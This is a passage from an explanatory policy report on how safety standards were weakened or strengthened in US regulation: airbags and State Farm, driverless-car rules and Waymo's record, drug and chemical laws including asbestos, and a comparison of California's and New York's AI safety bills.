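State Farm, an insurer that would have paid for fewer injuries under the rule, sued over the repeal. In June 1983 the Supreme Court held that the repeal was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an agency decision made without adequate reasons. A decision is arbitrary and capricious if the agency relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to reflect expert judgement. The Court also held that an agency must justify repealing a rule as carefully as adopting one.

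All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags. If people would detach the automatic belts, the obvious response was to require airbags instead, yet NHTSA had not discussed that option. White wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag and lost, and that its choice of a worse device was no reason to drop the rule. Five justices also thought NHTSA had dismissed detachable belts too quickly. An automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it, while an ordinary belt has to be fastened on every trip, so people who wore belts only sometimes would probably have worn automatic ones more often.

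Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the other four, found the explanation about belts adequate. He added that the agency's change of mind seemed related to the election of a new president, which he considered a perfectly reasonable basis for reconsidering costs and benefits, as long as the agency stays within the law. This is a serious objection to treating every political change as suspect. Voters are entitled to choose a government that wants cheaper cars, but that government should say that it accepts more deaths in return for lower prices, and NHTSA had not said so.

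The Court could only send the matter back to the department. In 1984 Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a compromise, which a Justice Department brief later described as the product of nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking and litigation. Carmakers had to phase in passive restraints, such as airbags, from September 1986, but the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat-belt laws by April 1989. They then spent heavily lobbying states for such laws. Many states passed them, but too few met the federal criteria, so the requirement stood. Belt use rose from about 14% in 1984 to roughly half of front-seat occupants by 1990, and the clause ended up saving many lives.

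Buyers had also begun to want airbags. Chrysler, by then under Iacocca, made driver airbags standard in all its American-built cars by 1990. Congress required airbags the next year, although according to Frontline, safety advocates gave up a rule on SUV rollovers to get the requirement.

### What the delay cost

NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives in the United States between 1987 and 2017, including 2,790 in 2017, when nearly every car had them. Official forecasts of the annual number had been much higher. In 1971 the Department of Transportation expected passive restraints to save 5,500 lives a year once most cars had them. NHTSA forecast about 12,000 a year in 1977 and about 9,000 in 1980. Those forecasts assumed that few people would wear seat belts, and airbags also proved less effective than officials had hoped.

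A rough estimate of the cost of delay needs only one step. Suppose a device saves $L$ lives a year once every car has it. Each model year's cars then save about $L$ lives over their whole time on the road, because the fleet in any one year is a mixture of cars of every age. Delaying the device by $n$ model years therefore costs about

$$\text{lives lost} \approx n \times L.$$

The 1981 repeal delayed full coverage from the 1984 to the 1990 model year, so $n = 6$. The estimated loss of life is about 17,000 using the measured figure for 2017 and 54,000 using the 1980 forecast.

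The lower number is the better guide, but it also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the 1977 rule had survived and makers had carried out their plan to install detachable belts, the gain could have been far smaller. The 17,000 figure is roughly the number of lives lost by not requiring airbags in those six years. NHTSA had failed to consider requiring them. The earlier delays add up to eight model years, from 1976 to 1984, and about 22,000 more lives by the same calculation. That estimate is less certain because airbags designed in the mid-1970s would have been cruder than later ones.

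### The makers' case

In 1971 the department expected airbags to cost $1.5 to $2 billion a year by 1976. Divided by 5,500 lives, that is between $270,000 and $360,000 per life saved, more than the roughly $200,000 that NHTSA, in an estimate published in 1972, put as the cost to society of a traffic death. The rule would have failed a cost-benefit test that counted only deaths. But the department also expected airbags to prevent 200,000 disabling injuries a year, and the benefits would have matched the costs if preventing each injury was worth only $2,000 to $4,500. The rule would therefore have been good value by the government's figures, and probably still reasonable value if it had prevented half as many deaths and injuries.

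Makers also said the technology wasn't ready. They had a point in 1971, when nobody had sold a car with an airbag to the public. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the requirement in principle but found that NHTSA had not specified its crash-test dummy precisely enough for an objective test. The makers' argument weakened after GM sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s and the airbags worked well in real crashes. By 1981 NHTSA considered the technology sound.

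The strongest point in the carmakers' favour emerged only in the 1990s. By NHTSA's count, airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes killed more than 290 people in the United States between 1990 and 2008. Many were children, and most wore no belt or wore it wrongly. The federal test was partly to blame, because it required cars to protect an average-sized man without a belt at 30 mph, so the bag had to inflate with great force. NHTSA let makers use weaker bags from 1997 and later required designs that adjust to the occupant. Airbags saved well over 100 people for each one they killed, but those deaths show that the industry's warnings about children and small adults were correct. A slower introduction with better testing might have prevented some of the deaths. Coleman's proposed trial could have served that purpose if it had not come with an indefinite suspension of the rule.

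### Federal and state rules for driverless cars

Car standards have always covered the vehicle, while states decide who may drive it. A driverless car is both vehicle and driver, and as of late 2026 no federal standard sets how well it must drive. A company doesn't need NHTSA's permission to put an automated driving system in an ordinary car that meets all the existing standards. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses such cars, with steering wheels and pedals still in place. The company must report serious crashes to NHTSA and recall its cars if they prove defective.

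Cars without pedals or mirrors face more federal scrutiny because they break rules written for human drivers, though whether a car has pedals is a poor guide to how well it drives. Their makers need an exemption, which covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. To get one, they must show that the car is as safe as a compliant one and that the exemption is in the public interest. In July 2026, Amazon's subsidiary Zoox received a two-year exemption, the first for a passenger car without manual controls. Zoox must keep reporting data to NHTSA, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. Tesla put its Cybercab into service in Austin without an exemption, and Techdirt reported in September 2026 that NHTSA was investigating.

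The Trump administration wants to change this in two ways. The first is to loosen the old standards. In June 2026 the Transportation Department proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in cars that no human will drive, and NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists similar changes proposed or planned for gear shifts, windscreen wipers, mirrors and lights. Most of these changes are sensible. A mirror is useless in a car with no driver, and Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, says cars would still have to meet the same performance requirements, such as stopping distance.

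The other change would add the first standards for driving itself, which NHTSA is developing with tests of specific skills. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Morrison hopes to finish them before Trump's term ends in January 2029. A $5 million industry consortium will gather data for the standards over three years, and makers would certify their own compliance. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) raises the concern that Zoox could gain too much influence, because NHTSA has promised oversight that will "evolve as Zoox's technology advances".

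The order of these changes matters more than any one of them. NHTSA expects that companies may no longer need individual exemptions once it has rewritten the old standards. Cars like Zoox's would then lose the only federal review they undergo before carrying passengers, possibly two years before any driving test replaced it.

For now, states fill much of the gap. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use, and can restrict or suspend each. A second state agency decides whether a company may charge for rides. In 2023 the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and the company failed to give the full facts. Other states require much less. Arizona, for example, relies mainly on a company's written assurances.

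NHTSA wants one national standard to replace this "patchwork". The 1966 Act already prevents a state from setting its own standard for any aspect of performance that a federal standard covers, so even a weak federal driving test could override stricter state tests. There is a precedent in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), where the Supreme Court in effect turned the airbag rule from a federal minimum into a maximum. It held that a woman injured in a 1987 Honda could not sue over its lack of an airbag, because her claim conflicted with the gradual phase-in of the 1984 compromise.

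### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo's safety record is the best evidence that driverless cars can be safer than human drivers. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to a Waymo analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, described the method in *Traffic Injury Prevention* when the company had driven 56.7 million miles. They counted every injury crash that involved a Waymo car, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, they used police reports and mileage data from the same cities, giving more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most.

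The human crash rate has to be adjusted upward because people don't report every crash to the police. NHTSA has estimated that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If Waymo's 82% reduction includes an adjustment of that size, removing the adjustment would still leave a reduction of about 74%. The difference would disappear only if Waymo had overstated the human crash rate more than fivefold, which seems very unlikely.

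The figure has other limits. Waymo did the analysis and chooses where and when its cars drive. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be a tougher comparison. Most of the miles were driven on city streets, since Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. Crash rates also don't cover some problems. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) mentions traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during power cuts, and NHTSA has complained of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews.

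The record on deaths is still too short. American drivers have killed about 1.1 to 1.2 people per 100 million miles in recent years, so one would expect only about three deaths in 270 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016), calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without any deaths to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as humans. With the rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance $m$ satisfies

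$$e^{-1.09\, m/10^{8}} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad m \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

Waymo has now driven about that far, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man. Waymo was not to blame, but its method counts crashes regardless of fault, so it needs many more miles before it can show a lower death rate.

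California restricted Waymo despite this record. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV called the company's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from the state's freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. In June the company had recalled nearly 4,000 cars for the same fault. Waymo pointed out that the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, but it also stopped freeway rides in other states.

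The ban is consistent with Waymo's safety record. An average over 270 million miles is weak evidence of how the cars handle a rare situation such as a closed lane with people working in it. Waymo's cars also share software, so they would all have the same fault, and a crash into a road crew could happen again before the company fixed it. The DMV acted six days after the incident, before anyone had died, whereas the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying for more than four months after the Lion Air crash.

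### Whether driverless cars face a lower standard than human drivers

The answer differs for each part of the standard.

| Part of the standard | Human driver | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted risk | No numerical limit | No numerical limit |
| Proof before driving | Eyesight, written and road tests | No federal driving test; state demands vary widely |
| Who checks | A state examiner | Mostly the company, with state review in California |
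| Who can stop it | Courts and the DMV, one driver at a time | The DMV, for a whole fleet at once; NHTSA, by recall |

In some states, driverless cars face less scrutiny before they reach the road than a teenager does, because no official has to watch one drive, though a 20-minute road test would prove little about software that can pass it easily and still fail at a construction site. Once on the road, driverless cars face much more scrutiny than human drivers. Companies have to report their crashes, and California can take hundreds of cars off the freeway within a week. A person who drove into a closed lane would probably get a fine, and the authorities would not hear about most drivers' minor mistakes.

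If driverless cars really have 82% fewer injury crashes, delaying them by holding them to a higher standard leads to more injuries, as delaying airbags did. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, blames lawyers who profit from crashes for keeping safer cars off the road. This safety argument is good against blanket bans on driverless cars, but weaker against a ban limited to the roads where a known fault keeps recurring. It also applies only to companies with a record like Waymo's, and federal law would let a newcomer with no record put its software on the road in an ordinary car.

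### The dilution test

The 1971 delay of the airbag rule meets all three parts of the test, and the evidence for it is better than for any of the nuclear or aviation cases. The department had adopted a stricter deadline, and the president ordered a change after meeting the companies. Doubts about the technology were real, but Ehrlichman's stated reasons included the industry's friendship, and the department's own estimates still favoured the rule. Coleman's suspension of the rule in 1976 also counts, because he found the devices feasible and acted on a prediction about public opinion.

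The 1981 repeal is a harder case because NHTSA did have new information about the belts that carmakers planned to install. But that information was about choices the industry itself had made, and it was a reason to tighten the rule. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court in effect asked the test's third question and found that the evidence did not explain the change. Public demand, the courts and Congress reversed the weakening of the rule, but this took until the 1990s.

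Most of the changes for driverless cars so far have not diluted safety standards. Dropping the brake pedal has a plain technical reason, and Zoox had to meet a test of equivalent safety. A better candidate for dilution is NHTSA's decision in June 2025 to relax its 2021 crash-reporting order by exempting some less serious crashes. Tesla had opposed the order, and Reuters reported that Trump's transition team wanted to scrap it. NHTSA said it was cutting duplicate and unimportant reports, which is plausible for minor damage, so the change is at most a mild case of dilution.

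The larger risk is from future changes. If NHTSA ends the need for exemptions before it has a driving standard, or if a weak federal standard overrides California's permits, the test's first two questions will have clear answers. A stricter check already exists, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has said that faster exemptions will help American companies "out-compete international rivals". The outcome would then depend on whether the companies' safety data had become good enough to justify the change. Waymo's data might be good enough, at least for city streets.

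## Medicines and industrial chemicals: one standard raised, one diluted

Political pressure delayed the airbag for years, but it has also made some safety standards much stricter. Congress strengthened American drug law in 1938 and again in 1962, each time after a medicine had done terrible harm, and a company now has to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Congress did not regulate industrial chemicals generally until 1976, and that law left about 62,000 of them on the market without requiring tests. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then took ten years to write a ban on asbestos, and a court struck down most of it two years later.

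### The disasters behind the drug laws

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), most people involved thought the Act was obsolete by the 1930s, but a bill to replace it had stalled in Congress.

In September 1937 the Tennessee company S. E. Massengill was shipping Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid version of an early antibacterial drug. Its chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a close relative of antifreeze, and its laboratory had approved the appearance, taste and smell. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the elixir, and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* explains that the agency had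 no authority over unsafe drugs. It could seize the bottles only because an "elixir" had to contain alcohol, and this one contained none.

The bill became law in June 1938, after five years in Congress. The FDA's history credits the public outcry with getting it passed and reshaping its drug provisions. Companies now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it if the agency did not object within 60 days.

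The next reform began in 1959, when Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry's prices. His bill would have required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to license their patents to competitors after three years. In June 1962 government officials and Senate staff met the industry's lawyers without telling Kefauver and agreed on a much weaker version.

A month later the Washington Post reported that an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. Doctors abroad had prescribed it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. Its American distributor, William S. Merrell, had applied to sell it in September 1960. Kelsey found the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly asked for more, and each request restarted the 60-day review period. About 20,000 Americans took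 the drug anyway, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, because no law stopped Merrell from giving it to doctors for unregulated trials. American officials linked 17 births with defects to the drug.

Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously that October, with clauses that the FDA had drafted to prevent another thalidomide. But the law was only loosely a response to the disaster. Thalidomide was a safety failure, and a stubborn reviewer had been able to block it under the 1938 Act. The biggest new requirement was proof of effectiveness, which Kefauver had wanted before most Americans had heard of the drug. The industry had to accept that requirement, but it protected its prices because Kefauver's patent clause had already been cut from the bill and was not restored.

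### What a company has to prove

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the results to the FDA, which has 30 days to block trials on people. In early trials, usually on a few dozen volunteers, researchers look for side effects and a tolerable dose. In somewhat larger trials, they look for signs that the drug works. The final trials may involve thousands of patients and compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.

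The company submits all this to the FDA, whose own doctors and statisticians check the data and often reanalyse them. The FDA must explicitly approve the drug, as its silence no longer counts as approval. The law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled trials run by qualified experts. For decades the FDA generally took this to mean two successful trials, although since 1997 the law has also allowed it to accept one trial with supporting evidence.

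The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. Expert panels reviewed several thousand of them. According to the FDA, companies have since had to withdraw or relabel thousands of prescription products that lacked evidence of safety or effectiveness.

### The cost of slow approval

Sam Peltzman, whose model of regulation treats voters as a counterweight to industry, published the best-known attack on the 1962 law in 1973. New drugs reaching American patients had fallen from about 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and blamed the law for nearly all of the shortfall. He also found little sign that doctors had wasted much money on useless new drugs before 1962. He concluded that patients had lost more than they gained,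 and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on medicines.

McGuire, Nelson and Spavins replied in 1975 that prescribing habits are poor evidence of whether a drug works. Many patients recover without treatment, so a doctor can go on prescribing a useless drug for years. The review of older drugs supports this objection, since the panels found no good evidence for many widely used products. The number of new drugs had also begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) calculated that the number of new drugs per dollar of research dropped about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the British figure shows roughly what would have happened anyway, the American law and other American causes together halved the number of new drugs per dollar of research. That is still a large loss, though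 much smaller than Peltzman's estimate.

The evidence from individual drugs was also mixed. In the 1970s William Wardell, a pharmacologist who popularised the term "drug lag", estimated that practolol, a British heart drug, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol then turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Related drugs without this effect did prevent deaths after heart attacks, but American patients waited years for them.

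A simple calculation shows when waiting is worth it. Suppose one more year of trials would reveal whether a drug is dangerous. If it is good, it will save $L$ lives a year. If it is bad, it will kill $K$ people before the company withdraws it. With a probability $q$ that the drug is bad, the extra year saves lives on balance only if

$$qK > (1-q)L, \qquad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{L}{K+L}.$$

For a drug that could save 1,000 people a year or kill 10,000, the delay is justified if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about 9%. If the drug could save 10,000 people a year, the chance would have to exceed 50%. A regulator that demands the same proof for every disease will therefore be too strict for deadly diseases or too lax for mild ones.

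AIDS activists made this case in the 1980s, on behalf of patients who expected to die before the trials ended. In October 1988, more than 1,000 protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters. The agency could already move fast when the evidence was clear. In 1987 it had approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in under four months, after a trial in which 19 patients taking the placebo died, compared with one taking the drug. But the activists wanted access to drugs still in trials, and approval based on earlier signs of benefit.

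In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as immune cell count or tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. That year Congress also let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to deadlines for reviewing drugs.

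Surrogates can mislead. In 1993 the British and French Concorde trial showed that early AZT treatment raised patients' immune cell counts but did not help them live longer. But the FDA also used surrogates to approve several of the drugs in the combinations that more than halved American AIDS deaths between 1995 and 1997.

The results for other diseases are weaker. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) found that, after more than five years, companies had confirmed a clinical benefit for 20 of the 46 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared protein deposits from the brain. But ten of the eleven members of the agency's advisory committee had rejected the main evidence that the drug helped patients, and the other was uncertain. Its maker, Biogen, discontinued it in 2024. By then Congress had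 allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

### The chemicals left on the market

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers chemicals used in products such as plastics, solvents and building materials, but not medicines, food additives or pesticides, which have their own laws. It treated chemicals already in use differently from new ones.

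| | New medicine since 1962 | New chemical, 1976–2016 | Chemical already in use in 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to supply safety data | The company | The company, but only data it already had | Usually nobody |
| What happened without data | It stayed off the market | It could go on sale after 90 days unless EPA acted | It stayed on the market |
| What EPA or the FDA had to show to stop it | That the company's proof was inadequate | That it might present an unreasonable risk | That it did present an unreasonable risk |

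According to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, companies typically didn't test new chemicals before notifying EPA, so the agency had to predict toxicity from similar molecules, using computer models that were not always accurate. Companies also estimated how much of a chemical they would make, but they usually didn't have to tell EPA if production later grew far beyond the estimate.

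Before EPA could order tests on an existing chemical, it generally had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that people were exposed to a lot of it. It also had to show that existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary. It did this for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 existing chemicals. At about eight a year, ordering tests on all of them would have taken roughly 8,000 years. In 1998 EPA turned to a voluntary programme, and companies began providing basic data on about 2,800 chemicals made or imported in large amounts but declined to cover another 300.

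### The asbestos ban

Asbestos should have been the easiest of these chemicals to ban. By the 1960s scientists widely agreed that it caused cancer. EPA chose it as a test case for the new law and announced in 1979 that it planned to act. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023) reconstructs what happened next from EPA's internal records. President Reagan's first appointees at the agency stopped work on a rule and spent two years seeking a voluntary agreement with the industry. By spring 1984 their successors had two rules ready that together would have banned nearly all uses of asbestos.

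Reagan had given the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) power to review major rules before publication. The Asbestos Information Association, the manufacturers' trade group, lobbied OMB privately, as did the Canadian embassy, since Quebec owned a large stake in asbestos companies. Instead of a ban, the trade group wanted exposure limits set by the workplace safety agency, OSHA. OMB adopted this argument and held the rules past its 60-day deadline. In September 1984 it told EPA's staff that it "does not intend to release the rule". Political appointees then directed EPA's lawyers to reverse their reading of the law, and EPA announced that it had to refer asbestos to OSHA. EPA proposed a new rule only in January 1986, after a congressional investigation.

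EPA's final rule of 1989 banned most asbestos products in three stages. The agency expected it to save 148 lives by 2000, or 202 without discounting future lives, and to cost $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban, chiefly because the 1976 law required EPA to use the "least burdensome" way of reducing a risk to a reasonable level. EPA had compared a complete ban with no further action under the law. The court wanted it to start with the mildest option, such as a warning label, and work out the costs and benefits of each step up to a ban.

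The judges also objected that EPA had counted only 13 years of benefits, although asbestos often takes decades to cause disease, and had then used the lives it left out of that count to justify the expensive parts of the rule. They also faulted the agency for refusing to assess the substitutes for asbestos, some of which were known to cause cancer.

Asbestos pipe was the worst case. Banning it would have saved about three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million each. But pipe made up about 28% of the cost of the whole rule and only about 2% of the lives. Without pipe, EPA's figures give

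$$\frac{\$322 \text{ to } \$573 \text{ million}}{145 \text{ lives}} \approx \$2.2 \text{ to } \$4.0 \text{ million per life},$$

which several federal agencies of the time would have accepted. Counting the lives saved after 2000 would have lowered the cost per life further. A better analysis might therefore have saved most of the ban, and Rothschild's records show why EPA did not produce one. Its officials disliked putting a price on lives and distrusted cost-benefit analysis, which they associated with OMB's attempts to block their rules.

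Environmental Law Reporter (1992) records that the court clarified its decision when EPA asked about the first stage of the bans. The bans on new uses and on products that companies no longer made remained in place. EPA did not ban another existing chemical under this power until after Congress changed the law in 2016.

### The 2016 reform and the asbestos ban of 2024

By the 2010s, 38 states had passed their own laws on toxic chemicals. Manufacturers can't easily make a different product for each state, so the chemical industry came to want a stronger federal law that would override state ones. The 2016 reform dropped the "least burdensome" test and required EPA to review existing chemicals. The agency must now ignore cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, but it must still weigh costs when it chooses how to address the risk. In exchange, once EPA finds that a use of a chemical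 poses no unreasonable risk, states generally can't restrict that use.

Rothschild thinks the Democrats who negotiated this made a bad bargain. They gave up state powers in exchange for removing a cost test that they blamed for the loss of the asbestos ban. Rothschild attributes that loss to OMB's interference and EPA's weak analysis instead. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that EPA had missed most of its deadlines since 2016.

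In March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos American companies still imported. It had proposed giving chlorine plants two years to replace their asbestos filters. The final rule gives them at least five years, and up to 12 for a company with several plants. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) reports that the Trump administration announced in 2025 that it would reconsider the ban, then dropped the plan in July.

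On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which had rejected the 1989 asbestos ban, dismissed every challenge to the new one in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*. The judges held that none of the challengers had shown the concrete injury needed for standing, the right to sue. The industry associations had not identified members whom the rule harmed, and the steelworkers' union, which wanted more protection, had not named an exposed worker. The ban therefore stands, although no court has ruled that it is lawful. It doesn't cover other types of asbestos or the asbestos already in buildings.

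Two months earlier the court had struck down another EPA rule from 2024, on methylene chloride, a solvent whose fumes can kill. Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, reports that the rule banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and set strict exposure limits for the rest. The court held that EPA must show an unreasonable risk for each use separately, and that the agency had no good evidence for assuming that workers wear no protective equipment. Yet Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*, points out that in 2020 the first Trump administration had found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of the 53 uses. EPA lost this case even though the reform had removed the test that defeated the asbestos ban.

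### Why the outcomes differed

The speed of the harm and an obvious cause seem to matter more than the number of deaths, though they explain when Congress acted better than they explain what it required. The elixir killed within days, and photographs of children with missing limbs made thalidomide hard to ignore. Asbestos usually kills decades after exposure, by which time the victim may have worked for several employers. Yet it had far more American victims, at least 300,000 in the twentieth century by a low estimate that Rothschild cites, against 17 births linked to thalidomide. People often explain the strictness of drug law by its visible victims, but asbestos victims were visible too, since thousands of them had sued by the 1980s.

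It also helped that the elixir was one product from one company, which other drugmakers had little reason to defend. Asbestos went into brakes, roofing, pipes and many other products, each with its own manufacturers and replacement cost. The courts made EPA justify its bans product by product or use by use. The FDA also reviews each drug for each use, but that doesn't stop it from keeping a drug off the market, because the company pays for the evidence.

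The FDA had the advantage of being an established agency when both disasters happened. It could send out inspectors in 1937 and supply Congress with draft clauses in 1962, whereas EPA was only six years old when it gained its powers over chemicals. EPA's inexperience can explain its slow start but not its later failures. By 1984 it had the staff, the evidence and two finished rules, but it still needed OMB's permission to publish them.

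The burden of proof best explains why the two standards diverged. A drug company loses sales every month that its drug remains unproven, so it has a strong reason to finish its trials. A chemical company can keep selling a product already on the market while the government studies it, so the company gains from every hearing, lawsuit or other delay. The methylene chloride case supports this explanation, because the 2016 reform changed the role of costs but still left EPA to prove the danger.

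When the FDA reviewed the medicines it had cleared before 1962, many stayed on sale for years while their makers contested the findings. So even a strong regulator is slow to remove products that people already use. Governments that license frontier models will face the same problem with models already released, and they can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

But Congress made a political decision about who bore the burden of proof. It placed the burden on drug companies after disasters that voters could see, and declined to place it on most chemical companies in 1976. The visible victims may therefore have mattered mainly because they led Congress to choose a rule that kept working after the public lost interest.

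### The dilution test

The laws of 1938 and 1962 raised the standard for medicines, so the test doesn't apply to them. Without thalidomide, the deal of June 1962 would have met the test, because officials and the industry's lawyers had weakened Kefauver's bill although nobody had learned anything new about the risks.

After an open political campaign, accelerated approval lowered the proof required to approve a drug. For AIDS drugs this does not count as dilution, because a fatal epidemic had made waiting much more dangerous. The approval of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, comes much closer to dilution. The FDA overrode its advisers after Biogen and patient groups had pressed for approval, and a congressional investigation later criticised the agency's unusually close work with Biogen. The FDA's supporters can point to a similar drug, lecanemab, which later slowed Alzheimer's slightly, but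 that result could not have justified the earlier decision.

The chemicals law of 1976 probably meets the test. Pesticide makers already had to supply safety data, so a stricter standard existed for a comparable hazard, and the chemical industry had fought the bill for years. Some exemption was reasonable because laboratories could not have tested 62,000 substances at once, but that does not explain why Congress set no timetable for working through them gradually, as the FDA was then doing with older drugs.

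OMB began blocking EPA's asbestos rules in 1984. This case meets all three conditions and is among the best documented so far. EPA had drafted the bans, the trade group's letters and telephone calls to OMB are on record, and the evidence that asbestos kills had grown stronger. The 1991 ruling weakened the standard but does not show that politics was the cause, because the manufacturers won in open court and EPA's analysis had real gaps.

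The 2024 ban gave chlorine plants longer deadlines after industry lobbying, but this may not have weakened the standard, since rebuilding a plant takes years and cities need chlorine to treat drinking water. The methylene chloride case is harder to judge. A court struck down the rule, but Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025) reports that EPA, under a new administration, had chosen not to defend some of the policies behind it. If EPA now writes a weaker rule, that rule will be compared with the 2024 version, and EPA will need new evidence about exposure to show that politics was not the reason for the change.

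## California and New York: what was removed from AI safety bills

Under the chemicals law of 1976, a company could keep selling a product while the government tried to prove it dangerous. AI developers had a similar advantage in February 2024, when Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to guard against catastrophes before releasing a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and signed a milder bill, SB 53, a year later. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it.

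### The four texts

Two columns of the table compare the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as it reached Newsom, with the law he later signed, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). The other two compare the bill that New York passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with its replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. All four texts mainly concern models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations.

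| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Mostly developers with revenue over $500 million a year | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training | As SB 53 |
| Duties before release | Test, add safeguards, and don't release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise risk assessments | Write a safety plan, add safeguards, and don't release if the risk is unreasonable | As SB 53, plus a statement of ownership |
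| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Shutdown ability | Yes, for models the developer controls | None | None | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including near misses | Within 15 days, mostly after death or injury | Within 72 hours, including near misses | Within 72 hours, mostly after death or injury |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
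| Liability | Court orders, damages and punitive damages | Fines only, except in whistleblower cases | Court orders as well as fines | Fines only |

None of these texts required developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. Under SB 1047, the developer would have judged whether its model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued if the developer judged badly. This was closer to how carmakers certify their own cars than to how regulators approve medicines, though the bill also required a yearly audit.

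SB 1047 would have allowed much larger fines than SB 53, but only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the first fine could have reached $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum. SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because it lets the state fine a company for a missing document before anyone is hurt.

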